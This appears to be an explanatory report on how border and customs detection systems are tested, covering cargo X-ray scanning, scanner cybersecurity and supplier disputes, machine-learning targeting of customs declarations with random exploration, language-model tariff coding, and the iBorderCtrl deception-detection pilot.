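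### Containers and the missing customs test

X-ray images of cargo are harder to interpret than those of baggage. A container scanner needs much higher-energy X-rays to get through steel walls and metres of goods, and at those energies different materials look more alike. Many drugs have no fixed shape, so a detector may have to identify a part of the load that is denser than the rest. This is easier in a container of identical boxes than in one full of scrap metal.

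Labelled container scans are also scarcer. None of the 15 main public datasets listed by Cani and colleagues consists of container scans, although at least one such dataset, CargoX, exists. Customs services have images from their own seizures, but real finds are rare and agencies have reasons to keep the scans confidential. Officers fully search few containers, so some scans labelled "clean" may show containers with drugs that nobody found. A model trained on such scans learns to treat a successful method of concealment as normal.

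Developers can create more examples by inserting a package into a scan digitally. Since the shares of the beam that get through multiply, the calculation for each pixel is simple:

share through both = share through container × share through package

A detector trained on X-ray images with contraband artificially inserted may learn traces of the insertion instead of the contraband, much as morph detectors learn the traces of particular software. It still needs testing with real packages in real containers.

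No common test of that kind exists for customs. *Customs control detection technologies*, a study of equipment for EU customs services based on interviews, surveys and public documents, found no standardisation in testing. It recommends developing standard test protocols and sharing training data, so that customs services can develop AI. Until then, each service has to assess suppliers' figures by itself or design its own trial. A result for fruit may not hold for machinery, so each kind of cargo needs its own planted packages. About 60 packages are enough to show a miss rate below 5% for one kind of cargo if the detector finds them all, so testing ten kinds would take about 600. National services could share the cost if they agreed on one protocol, as aviation authorities have done.

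### The people at the screen

Human screeners make mistakes, so they are an imperfect standard for software to match. Cani and colleagues describe the work as monotonous and stressful, and list fatigue and insufficient training among the causes of mistakes. Prohibited items are also rare, and people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when they seldom see it.

How an airport combines screeners and software matters as much as how good each is. Suppose the software flags 90% of weapons, a screener recognises 80% of those in the images viewed, and their mistakes are independent. If the screener views every image and either of them can send a bag for a search, they catch 98% of weapons. If the screener views only the flagged images and can dismiss the alarms, they catch 72%, which is worse than either alone. If staff instead search every flagged bag by hand and always find the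 weapon, they catch 90%.

Whether staff can open every flagged bag depends largely on the false alarm rate. When false alarms are frequent, the queue grows and staff are under pressure to clear alarms by looking at the screen instead. A screener who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms also has good reason to expect the next one to be false. The regulation requires staff to resolve alarms "to the satisfaction of the screener", a standard that fatigue or a long queue can lower.

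Airports can measure part of screeners' detection performance with threat image projection, which inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag while the screener is working. The software combines the two images by multiplication, as it does when producing training images. It records which weapons were inserted, so it can calculate a detection rate for each screener and tell them afterwards that the weapon was not real. Screeners also see weapons more often than they otherwise would. But they may come to recognise images they have seen before, and the method does not test whether they would find the item when searching the bag.

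When screeners see only the images that the software flags, what a test measures depends on when the simulated weapon is added. Adding it before the software analyses the image tests the software and the screener together. If it is added to an image the software has already flagged, the test covers only the screener, and the airport could record excellent results while the software missed real weapons.

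In a covert test, a tester carries a replica weapon through the checkpoint, which tests the scanner, software, screener and bag search together. Covert tests check what laboratory approval does not, but each one needs a trained person to go through the queue, so few are run. A checkpoint that catches 20 replicas in a row could still miss up to about 14% of replicas over the long run. Testers also need to vary the items and how they pack them, and include the kinds of object that Liu and colleagues made, because a smuggler will look for the combination that gets through.

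## Cybersecurity of border scanners

A laboratory's approval of a scanner means little if someone later tampers with the software or the images. The NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment Detection Equipment* (2026) examines this risk for X-ray scanners, radiation monitors, number plate readers and airport screening equipment. The group consists of EU member states, the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The assessment is advisory, and its main finding is that member states have no common approach to evaluating the risks, protecting the equipment or dealing with suppliers they distrust. It is dated 30 January, and the Commission published it in February with a parallel assessment of connected vehicles and its own *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026).

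### How the experts ranked the risks

National experts identified 13 risks and assigned each an impact category and a likelihood category. Delegates then settled the results in a workshop and follow-up discussions. A risk's score is its impact multiplied by its likelihood. Impact depends on spillover, such as harm to a police investigation, and on the value of the assets, which include people, equipment and data on how customs carries out its checks. The experts considered accidents and bad weather as well as possible attackers such as foreign states, criminals and insiders.

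The likelihood ratings have a weaker basis because the experts had difficulty finding objective evidence, so they mostly judged likelihood by the protections already in place. They rated the vast majority of the risks as unlikely, partly because most customs services still use their scanners as stand-alone machines. The group published the order of the risks but not their scores, so the gaps between them are unknown.

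| Rank | Risk | Detail from the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dependence on one or a few manufacturers | Makes all the other risks worse |
| 2 | Misuse of authorised access during installation or maintenance | Remote maintenance is general practice |
| 3 | Malware | Could arrive on a USB stick |
| 4 | Technical failure | Includes faulty updates |
| 5 | Back door into connected systems | Less likely while scanners stand alone |
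| 6 | Unauthorised surveillance | Criminals have watched customs premises |
| 7 | Unauthorised physical access | Existing protections are fairly effective |
| 8 | Missing access controls | More likely in ports |
| 9 | Natural events | Mainly heavy rain, overheating and cold |
| 10 | Denial of service (deliberately making equipment unavailable) | Manual inspection can serve as a fallback |
| 11 | Mixed hardware and software versions | Performance becomes unpredictable |
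| 12 | Failure in a connected network | Staff may be able to disconnect the scanner |
| 13 | Untrained staff | Moderate impact |

The group left AI-specific risks for a possible separate study. The ranking therefore covers tampering with the computer that runs a detection model, but not poisoned training data or objects designed to fool the model.

### Dependence, maintenance and malware

A few manufacturers from outside the EU dominate the scanner market, and they have quickly taken over the start-ups that EU research money helped to create. No customs service in the 27 member states can repair its own scanners. If the manufacturer is slow to fix a fault or has no spare parts, customs must do without the scanner or keep using it with the fault.

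Dutch customs depends heavily on the Chinese scanner manufacturer Nuctech. In 2023, more than 70 of its about 100 scanners came from Nuctech, including half of the eight large container scanners at Rotterdam and Schiphol, according to government answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2023), a Dutch parliamentary record. They were of different types, so one software flaw might not affect them all. HotNews.ro's *Raiduri UE, suspiciuni de spionaj și un ordin secret de la Beijing*, which retells a New York Times investigation, reports that Nuctech claims over 90% of the European market.

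EU funding has not removed the problem. The European Commission's *Customs Control Equipment Instrument Annual Progress Report 2024* (2025) covers a programme of about €1 billion that helps customs services buy equipment. Only nine of the 85 funded projects had finished by the end of 2024. About half of the 85 had received their grants only that year, but the Commission also reported procurement delays, mostly due to security concerns and tight national budgets. For some types of equipment, every major vendor is owned outside the EU.

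Maintenance ranks second because a technician with permission to open the scanner has already passed the controls meant to keep intruders out. At least one member state keeps no access records, and only a few have their own staff supervise the work. The assessment is inconsistent about supervision. It reports that all the experts considered maintenance to follow the "4-eye principle", which normally means a second person checks the work, but its conclusions describe unsupervised remote access by suppliers in a "vast number" of customs administrations.

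Some experts thought malware was unlikely to reach a stand-alone scanner, but a technician can introduce it on a USB stick. Ordinary antivirus software is not always a solution. In one member state, it caused serious disruptions and made the scanners temporarily unavailable.

### What a compromised scanner could do

An attacker who controlled a scanner's software could suppress its alarms or hide part of an image from the officer. Tests might reveal crude interference, because it would lower the detection rate. But if the software hid contraband only in containers chosen by a smuggler, the scanner would still pass tests that use packages planted in other containers.

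A large collection of leaked images could reveal to smugglers which goods customs inspects and what the scanner fails to show. The United States and Canada have raised the concern that a manufacturer could covertly send airport screening data to its foreign headquarters, exposing weaknesses at checkpoints.

An attacker could also use the scanner to reach other systems on its network. At an airport, these may include passenger databases, boarding gates and the locks on restricted areas. Firewalls and separate network segments can limit how far an intruder gets, but one member state said it struggled to guard against back doors because its equipment works as a "black box".

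Keeping scanners off the network prevents much of this damage, because an attacker then has to tamper with each machine or its updates. But the experts agreed that it also makes customs much worse at detecting contraband. The Dutch government said in 2023 that new detection algorithms might require connecting the scanners to the customs network, and promised not to connect them before checking that it was safe.

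Connecting scanners to a network makes their existing risk scores out of date. In an invented example, an expert rates a back door 4 for impact and 2 for likelihood on scales of 1 to 5, then multiplies the ratings to get a risk score of 8. If a network connection raises both ratings to 5, the score becomes 25, even though the scanner is unchanged.

The Commission's proposed customs reform included a Data Hub to link customs systems across the EU. Legislators adopted the reform in September 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026). When systems are shared, a country that refuses to buy from a supplier may still be exposed to that supplier's scanners in a neighbouring country.

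### Disputes in Belgium, Lithuania and the Netherlands

In February 2021, Belgium's finance minister defended customs' 12 existing Nuctech scanners. The scanners were standalone, and checks had found no transmission sources. In September, the State Security Service delivered a confidential analysis of Nuctech. When customs sought at least five new mobile scanners in 2022, it invited two other suppliers and gave the contract to Rapiscan, according to TenderWolf's *12 Nuctech customs scanners have been running for years*, a summary of the court case that followed.

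Nuctech's Polish subsidiary asked Belgium's Council of State, the highest administrative court, to suspend the award. It argued that its exclusion broke procurement law and EU rules on the free movement of goods, as The Brussels Times' *Belgium excludes Chinese technology from use in customs checks* reported. The court refused in May 2023. It accepted that the old scanners did not undermine the government's case, because the new ones would join a wider network. It also read the confidential analysis and found that it supported the risk assessment. The reasons included Chinese state control, the company's origins at Tsinghua University, and a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the intelligence services. Because the procedure was urgent, the court did not examine the analysis in depth.

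Lithuania's government blocked a Nuctech contract for airport baggage scanners in February 2021 because of the company's ties to the Chinese government, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. A Vilnius court later upheld the decision. Nuctech replied that it made the equipment in Poland under the strictest EU and national standards, LRT's *Lithuania blocks Chinese tech at airports over security concerns* reported. Six months after the block, a government commission let the same Polish subsidiary install an X-ray machine at a crossing on the Belarusian border, according to The Baltic Times' *China's Nuctech gets OK to install X-ray machine for Lithuanian customs* (2021). A government adviser cited the migrant crisis there. Lithuania evidently judged the risk by the site and the need as well as by the company.

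TNO, a Dutch research organisation, found that a breach of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the Netherlands' existing customs scanners would not currently endanger national security. This finding concerns the consequences of a breach and does not rule one out. TNO advised reconsidering its assessment if the technical set-up changed. In September 2024 customs withdrew a tender for five mobile container scanners, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024). The official reason was that customs now wanted more than five, but a new tender also had to wait for a study of scanner security.

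### Evidence of tampering and ties to a government

The EU assessment describes no confirmed case of a manufacturer or foreign government tampering with a border scanner. Its clearest incidents are two intrusions reported by member states, in which criminal organisations were watching customs premises to recover seized drugs. As far as the public record shows, Belgium and Lithuania based their decisions on who controlled the supplier and what a foreign government could demand of it.

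The lack of confirmed tampering cases is only weak reassurance, because customs services that have no access records and cannot inspect the software would probably miss careful tampering. A government can also reasonably reject a supplier even without proof of past sabotage, since a scanner may stay in use for many years. But excluding Nuctech does not make its competitors' scanners secure, because they also need updates and maintenance, and criminals can bribe any company's technicians.

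Nuctech said in December 2025 that it had "always operated independently", according to Xinhua's *Chinese firm Nuctech, China business chamber criticize "unfair" EU foreign subsidy probes* (2025). It was responding to a European Commission investigation into subsidies, which concerns unfair competition rather than tampering. ThePrint reported that Nuctech denies receiving unlawful subsidies. The Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068* (2026) traces control of Nuctech to the Chinese government through Nuctech's parent, Tsinghua Tongfang, and the China National Nuclear Corporation.

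In May 2026 Beijing ordered Chinese entities not to assist the EU's investigation of Nuctech, according to AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe into Nuctech*. In a separate case over the Commission's 2024 inspections, Nuctech's EU companies argue that handing over data held on a non-EU group company's servers would conflict with Chinese law, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*. Both disputes support the view that Chinese law can limit the group's cooperation with European authorities, but they are not evidence that anyone altered a scanner or copied its images.

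EU law on excluding suppliers on security grounds is still developing. In September 2026 an adviser to the EU's top court proposed that governments may exclude a supplier if they assess it individually, rely on sufficiently recent evidence and give reasons (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026, *Advocate General Biondi*). Under this proposal, the excluded company should learn at least the substance of the decision, and a court should see the whole file, including secret material. The opinion does not bind the court and comes from cases about cars and railway equipment. In December, member states reportedly dropped a plan to let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*). The EU will assess individual companies instead.

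### How customs could check its protections

The NIS Cooperation Group makes seven recommendations:

- stronger overall resilience;
- safer maintenance, repair and upgrades;
- common security protocols;
- use of the toolbox's measures, including those on high-risk suppliers;
- more sharing of information;
- security conditions in tenders and more joint purchasing;
- European detection technology.

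The group calls them "relatively generic", and none includes a test of whether a customs service has carried it out. Member states and the Commission will review progress on the toolbox after a year, according to the European Commission's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* (2026).

Customs can inspect logs or hire testers only if the contract allows it, so the tender conditions need to be settled first. Dutch customs says its security requirements are now more detailed and less optional, and that it excludes suppliers that fail them. A buyer could check compliance by making the supplier show that it meets each requirement before final payment.

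The toolbox also recommends buying from several vendors. This reduces dependence on any one of them but increases the number of hardware and software versions, which the ranking lists as the eleventh risk. A port could measure its dependence on a manufacturer by switching off all of that manufacturer's scanners for a shift and counting how many containers it can still inspect.

Customs could keep the remote maintenance connection closed until an officer opens it for an agreed session. An inspector would then try to connect outside a session and confirm that the attempt fails and appears in the access log. The log should be on a system that the supplier cannot edit. Inspectors could also compare the log with the supplier's invoices, since a repair that was billed but not logged means that the records are incomplete.

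A signed update carries a digital signature made with a secret key, and the scanner installs the file only if the signature is valid. Customs can test this by altering a copy of an update and checking that the scanner rejects it. The signature protects against changes made after the manufacturer signed the file, but not against a dishonest manufacturer or someone who has stolen the key. Customs could therefore also require its own approval of updates, and compare a digital fingerprint of the installed software with that of the version it tested.

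In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. They should be independent of the supplier and start with a maintenance technician's access, because that access is the second-ranked risk. They would try to change an image, suppress an alarm or reach the customs network without leaving a trace in the log. Even if they fail, attackers with more time or knowledge of the source code may still succeed.

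Customs needs to re-test detection after every change. A tester would need about 100 planted packages to have roughly a 90% chance of noticing that an update had cut the detection rate from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of blaming a harmless update. Re-testing on stored scans, as laboratories do with airport equipment, is cheaper. If the supplier says that an update does not affect detection, the old and new software should give identical results on the same scans, and the supplier should have to explain any difference. Stored scans would not reveal a worn-out sensor or malicious code that activates only for a particular container, so customs still needs live tests and control over who can change the software.

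In June, aviation authorities were still drafting a common method for regularly testing explosives scanners already in use, according to ECAC (2026). The Commission is preparing voluntary EU requirements for large X-ray scanners at customs and border posts.

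## Choosing which shipments customs will inspect

Customs can open or scan only a small share of the goods that cross a border, so it has to choose which ones before anyone has looked inside. Of the 90 countries covered by figures in *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023), about 40% physically inspect less than 5% of imports. Customs bases its choice mainly on the customs declaration, in which the importer states the goods' value, weight, origin and tariff code. Software that ranks declarations mostly falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list, so customs services largely have to set their own standard for it.

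### Rules and rankings

Older systems follow rules written by officers, such as "inspect every used car from a first-time importer". Officers can explain these rules easily, but have to rewrite them whenever methods of fraud change. A machine learning model instead uses the results of past inspections to score each new declaration. Customs then inspects the highest-scoring shipments first, and continues down the ranking for as long as it has inspectors available.

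To recover money, customs can score each shipment by multiplying the chance of fraud by the duty at stake. A 10% chance of recovering €5,000 is worth €500, while a 90% chance of recovering €100 is worth only €90. Customs needs a separate score for dangerous goods, because the duty on a parcel of fentanyl may be almost nothing. Nearly all the published results concern unpaid duty.

In 2020 more than 90 countries used ASYCUDA, a customs system designed by the United Nations that supports simple targeting rules, according to *DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020). Brazil, South Korea and New Zealand had built more advanced systems. The World Customs Organization (WCO) supplies a Cargo Targeting System, which analyses cargo manifests and air waybills. By June 2026, 26 customs administrations were running it, according to *Protecting Society* (WCO News, 2026).

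The 2025 report from the WCO Smart Customs Project advises customs services to pilot AI models before full use and audit them regularly for bias and inaccuracy. A consultant wrote the report with funding from China Customs, and it did not go through the WCO's formal approval process. In one of its examples, the US tax authority tried software that encoded auditors' knowledge as rules, but the software often misjudged individual cases and auditors frequently had to step in.

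Measured results are scarce because customs data is confidential. Most of the results below come from overlapping teams of researchers, many at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, who obtained import records through the WCO.

### Precision and recovered revenue

Suppose customs receives 1,000 declarations and can inspect 50, or 5%. Forty are false, and the unpaid duty on them totals €100,000. If customs inspects the 50 declarations that a model ranks highest, it finds 20 of the false ones, which account for €60,000 of the unpaid duty.

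- Precision at 5% = 20 ÷ 50 = 40%
- Recall at 5% = 20 ÷ 40 = 50%
- Revenue at 5% = €60,000 ÷ €100,000 = 60%

Precision is the share of inspections that find fraud. Even a perfect ranking could reach only 80% here, because there are 40 false declarations and 50 inspections. Some researchers therefore divide a model's precision by the highest possible value, which gives 50% in this example. They normalise revenue in the same way.

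Another model might find only 12 false declarations, but these would be worth €75,000. Its precision would be 24% and its revenue 75%. The treasury would prefer this model, though it would subject 38 honest importers to a search instead of 30. These figures all depend on the inspection rate, so a supplier's claim of "90% precision" means little unless the supplier also states that rate.

### DATE and the Nigerian records

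DATE, a model that Kim, Tsai and colleagues published in 2020, was an early success. It first builds 100 small decision trees. Each path through a tree is a combination of conditions, such as a weight above 100 kg and a quantity above five. A neural network then learns how much each combination matters for a given importer and tariff code. It produces two scores, one for the chance of fraud and one for the extra duty an inspection would bring in.

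The researchers used 1.9 million Nigerian import records from 2013 to 2017. They trained the model on records from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. The table shows what inspectors would have found by checking the top 1%.

| How customs ranks declarations | Precision | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Highest declared value first | 2.8% | 15.2% |
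| Standard decision-tree model | 90.0% | 24.6% |
| DATE, by chance of fraud | 92.7% | 45.0% |
| DATE, by expected extra duty | 82.3% | 49.3% |

The paper's summary gives 92.7% precision and 49.3% of revenue together, but no single ranking achieved both. DATE outperformed the standard model mainly in revenue.

A technical glitch also affected the records. For fraudulent declarations, the researchers received the values officers had corrected instead of the values importers had declared, so a model could learn to recognise the correction. To check for this, the researchers cut the values of fraudulent declarations by about 40%. Precision in the top 1% hardly changed, but revenue in the top 5% fell from 84% to about 77%. The size of the cut was a guess, so the check is reliable only if importers had understated values by about that much.

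The WCO offered DATE to its members, and Nigeria began a pilot at two ports in March 2020. Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* reported that the model detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than full inspection. That figure may come from the test on historical records rather than from the ports, since dividing the test's 92.7% precision by the 2.24% fraud rate gives 41. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai et al., 2020), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that the pilot showed changes in trade could be "fatal" to the model's performance.

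### Fraud in the goods nobody opened

Nigeria inspected nearly every import, so the researchers knew which declarations were false, except in cases of outright smuggling. A customs service that inspects only the 5% of imports its model selects doesn't learn which of the other declarations were false.

Suppose a customs service receives 10,000 declarations a week and can inspect 500. The model that selects them was trained on last year's results, before a gang began undervaluing phones, so it may miss the gang's shipments.

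| Goods | Declarations | Actually false | False by the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Phones | 1,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 80 | 80 |

In the first week, customs inspects 500 cars and finds 150 false declarations. It adds the results to the training data, which gains 500 cars and no phones. The estimate for phones therefore stays at 1%, and customs inspects another 500 cars in the second week. Every week, precision is 30%, as the model predicted, and 500 false phone declarations pass. If car fraud declined, customs would notice the drop but could not tell from its results where the fraud had gone.

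Seizure statistics also depend on where customs officers look. Postal and express shipments make up 44.8% of the cases in the WCO's seizure database, partly because the organisation's main enforcement operations focus on them, according to WCO News.

Now suppose the service inspects 400 cars and draws the other 100 inspections at random from the remaining 9,600 declarations. On average, the sample includes about ten phone consignments, five of them false, and eight false declarations in all. Customs can then estimate how many false declarations remain among the goods the model did not select:

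9,600 × 8/100 = 768

The true number is 760. With only 100 random inspections, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 400 to 1,440. Even this wide interval lies entirely above the model's estimate of 270 for these goods, so customs has good evidence that the estimate is too low.

That week the service finds 128 false declarations, 22 fewer than it would have found without the random sample. Once the model has learned to detect the phone fraud, 400 targeted inspections find about 200 false declarations a week, and the random inspections find about seven more. If there had been no phone fraud, the service would have found about 27 fewer false declarations every week because of the sample, and would have learned only that the model was still right.

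Researchers use "exploitation" for inspecting the most suspicious cases and "exploration" for inspecting cases that could improve the model. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes the same trade-off in online shopping. In insurance, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the claims with the highest predicted risk can keep a model from ever learning the right pattern. It proposes drawing cases at random in proportion to their predicted risk. In the example above, this method would send about 13 of the 500 inspections to phones and find six or seven false declarations. Because the chances of selection differ, customs would have to weight the results to estimate the total. A phone consignment with a one-in-78 chance of selection would count as 78 consignments.

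### Replaying years of imports

Kim, Mai and colleagues tested exploration on full records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. They fed a simulated customs service one week of imports at a time and revealed the inspection results only for the goods it selected. The inspection rate started at 100% and fell by ten percentage points a week to 10%. One version selected all the goods with DATE, and another selected 90% with DATE and the rest at random. The revenue figures are shares of the most that a 10% inspection rate could have recovered.

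| Country | Imports | Fraud rate | Revenue, DATE only | Revenue, DATE with 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

Trade in country T changed quickly. For one group of clothing, for example, a new source country displaced the two that had dominated. The version without exploration kept selecting the same traders, so its 410,949 inspections covered only 1,392 importers. Many of these inspections were wasted, since 5.9% of the 255,221 items that only this version selected were fraudulent, which is below the country's average.

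In the mixed version, the exploratory inspections alone reached 8,744 importers. Each exploratory inspection brought in about $180, compared with about $1,400 for a targeted one, but what the model learned from them made targeted inspections far more productive. Overall, about 28% of the mixed version's inspections found fraud, compared with 12% for DATE alone.

More elaborate exploration, which favours varied items that the model is uncertain about, raised country T's revenue only to 57.7%. Plain random selection also gives an unbiased estimate of the fraud that the model misses, an advantage that the revenue figures don't reflect.

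The best share of inspections to choose at random varies by country. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler model and added a fourth country, C. "Concept drift" here means distribution shift that develops over time. The best random share was 20% in country C, 10% in country T, and zero in countries M and N. Because no customs service could know its best share in advance, the paper introduces ADAPT, a method that adjusts the share over time. ADAPT measures how much new declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks, and gives preference to shares that have worked well before.

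| Country | Revenue, ranking only | Revenue, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|
| C | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| M | 61.9% | 56.2% |
| N | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| T | 14.1% | 43.9% |

(The inspection rate was 2% in country M and 10% elsewhere.)

Exploration therefore works like insurance. It reduced revenue by three to six percentage points in countries M and N, where trade was stable, but raised it by about two points in country C and 30 in country T, where trade was changing. The relative gain was largest among first-time importers in country T, from whom ADAPT recovered 13.2% of the possible revenue, compared with 1.1% for the pure ranking.

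These results come from replays of records from 2013 to 2019. Traders in a replay cannot react to being inspected, and the simulated inspectors never miss anything that the original ones found. The gains may differ in size at a European port, but the way the pure ranking failed in country T doesn't depend on conditions specific to Africa.

A shortage of labels hurts a model even when the labels are unbiased. Singh and colleagues kept the inspection results for a random 5% of past declarations and hid the rest. Among the 1% of declarations that DATE ranked highest, its precision was then 80.3% in one country, 15.2% in another and 4.5% in a third. Their own model, GraphFC, links declarations that share an importer or tariff code, so it can also learn from goods that nobody inspected. It raised precision in the second country to 40.1% but left it unchanged in the third. Customs services face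 a harder problem because the declarations they inspect are not a random sample.

Countries could also share what they know about customs fraud. Park et al. (2022), in *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection*, tested this on over 8 million declarations and reported that participating countries might detect fraud 2 to 11 times as well.

### Tariff codes from language models

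A tariff code determines the duty on a product and any restrictions on importing it. The first six digits are standardized internationally, and countries add their own, often for a total of ten. In an example from Kim, Tsai and colleagues, a television carries 8% duty and a computer monitor none, so an importer can save money by declaring a television as a monitor.

Language models can suggest a tariff code from a written description of the goods. Yuvraj and Devarakonda tested this in *ATLAS* (2025), using rulings in which US customs had decided the correct code. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model they trained on such rulings, got all ten digits right in 40% of cases and the first six in 57.5%. Without special training, GPT-5-Thinking got all ten right in 25% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13.5%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what current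 ones can do. Goods in rulings are also harder to classify than everyday imports, since traders usually ask for a ruling when the code is in doubt.

The scores still show how accurate a model must be before customs can use it to catch false codes. If customs flagged every declaration whose code differed from the model's answer, a model with 40% accuracy would cause it to flag 60% of honest declarations. Even a model with 98% accuracy would cause it to flag one in 50, which could use up much of a 5% inspection budget.

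Overall accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Confusing two kinds of cotton shirt with the same duty loses no revenue, while a wrong code for a restricted chemical could let the chemical through unchecked. A useful test would count the errors that change the duty or lift a restriction. Customs would need to repeat the test when tariffs change, because a model trained on old rulings may give codes that no longer exist.

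*Cross-Border e-Commerce Customs Risk Management* (Rukanova, Dauwels and colleagues, 2026) explored linking product data to X-ray images in an early pilot with ten packages of textiles and toys. Ten packages are enough to find practical problems but too few to measure accuracy, since even ten correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

### Traders and insiders who work against the model

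Some ways of defeating a targeting model appear in customs records, while others are so far only plausible.

| Tactic | Evidence in the customs studies |
|---|---|
| Declaring a false value, code or origin | Documented, and the main thing the models look for |
| Mixing false declarations with honest ones | Documented in country T |
| Registering under a new name to lose a bad record | Suspected in Nigeria, where rare and new importers had higher fraud rates |
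| Working out what the model ignores | Hypothetical |
| Corrupting inspection results | Documented as an accident in Nigeria, hypothetical as an attack |
| Changing scores or exemptions from inside | Hypothetical |
| Writing a description that manipulates a language model | Hypothetical |

One importer in country T made 59 declarations between January 2015 and August 2017, eight of them false. In the simulation, the model selected none of the 59 when it ran without exploratory inspections. When these were included, one exposed a fraud, and the updated model then caught several more.

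A trader who studies which shipments get through can learn to avoid inspection under a fixed ranking, but cannot predict a random draw. But random checks are a weak deterrent on their own. If customs randomly inspects 1% of declarations, an importer who files 59, eight of them false, has a 45% chance of at least one inspection but a less than 8% chance of having a false declaration inspected.

False inspection results in the training data could do lasting damage. Suppose an importer bribes an officer to record 20 fraudulent shipments as clean. The model learns that the importer is safe and stops selecting its goods, so the importer can continue the fraud without further bribes. To guard against this, customs can have a second team re-inspect a random sample of shipments recorded as clean before those shipments leave the port. By the rule of three, 300 re-inspections without a discrepancy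 would suggest that fewer than 1% of the clean results are wrong.

An insider could also remove a shipment from the inspection list after the model has ranked it. To detect this, customs could store each day's ranking on a system that the targeting staff cannot edit and compare it with the inspections that took place. The record should include the model version, the rules and any exemptions, so that an auditor can reproduce the score.

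### A requirement customs could test

Before a customs service buys a model, the supplier should replay several years of the service's past imports in date order, revealing inspection results only for the goods that the model or a random draw selects. A short replay can favour the wrong system. In country C, pure ranking did best for more than two years, until the version with 20% exploration overtook it. The model should recover more duty than the service's existing rules with the same number of inspections, both overall and from first-time importers. A service that has always inspected selectively lacks results for most of its past imports, so it would first need to build up a random sample.

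Once the model is in use, the requirement could read as follows:

- At least one inspection in ten goes to a shipment drawn at random from those the model did not select. Someone outside the targeting team runs the draw, and inspectors do not know which shipments it chose.
- Every quarter, customs estimates the share of false declarations among the goods the model passed over, with a confidence interval.
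- If the estimate exceeds an agreed limit, or targeted inspections find fraud no more often than random ones, customs goes back to its written rules and increases the random share until the model has passed a new test.

In the last two years of the replay by Mai and colleagues for Country T, selecting shipments purely by the model's ranking reached 11.1% of the highest possible precision, while purely random selection reached 10.4%. A customs service without a random sample would have had no way to tell that its model had become little better than random selection.

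A customs service that receives a million declarations a year and inspects 5% of them would carry out 5,000 random inspections if it chose a tenth of its inspections at random. If 2% of these found fraud, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.6% to 2.4%, which is precise enough to check whether a model stays within a set limit. A group that makes up a twentieth of imports, such as new importers, would get only 250 of these inspections, and the interval would be about 0.9% to 4.6%. Customs would need to sample more heavily from the groups it worries about most.

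Random inspection is a poor way to test how well a model detects rare dangers. If one shipment in 10,000 contained cocaine, 5,000 random inspections would have about a 60% chance of finding none. For rare dangers, customs could insert test declarations modelled on past seizures and count how many the model ranks high enough for inspection. This takes little work because nobody has to pack a container, but it tests only smuggling methods that customs already knows.

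## Scoring travellers and summarising asylum claims

Software that scores or summarises what travellers and asylum seekers say is hard to test, because measuring its error rate requires cases in which the right answer is known. Border and asylum officials often can't find out the right answer, whereas customs officers can open a container to check their targeting model. Officials can't directly verify a traveller's intentions, and an asylum seeker's account of an attack in another country may have no surviving witness.

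### A lie detector tested on 32 people

iBorderCtrl was a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 on about €4.5 million of EU money. Travellers would register online before a trip and answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam filmed their faces. Software would score the answers for deception and pass a risk score to the officer at the border. Pilots took place in Hungary, Latvia and Greece, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*, a profile by a group that investigates automated decisions.

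The developers describe the lie detector in O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*. It follows 38 "channels", such as whether the left eye is half closed, and summarises each second of video as 38 numbers. A neural network turns these into a score *d* between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer is the average over its *n* usable seconds:

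*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

The software calls an answer truthful if *D* is −0.05 or lower, deceptive if it is +0.05 or higher, and unknown in between.

To train and test the system, 32 volunteers each packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions. Fifteen told the truth. The other 17 had a false identity and a prohibited item in their luggage, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. A researcher controlled the border guard, which was a still picture with a synthetic voice.

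The interviews produced 86,586 one-second samples. When the training and test data contained different seconds from the same people, the best network was correct about 97% of the time. A border agency would use it on strangers, so the researchers also ran nine tests, each time using one truthful and one deceptive volunteer who were not in the training data. Accuracy fell to 75.55% for truthful people and 73.66% for deceptive ones, and results for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%.

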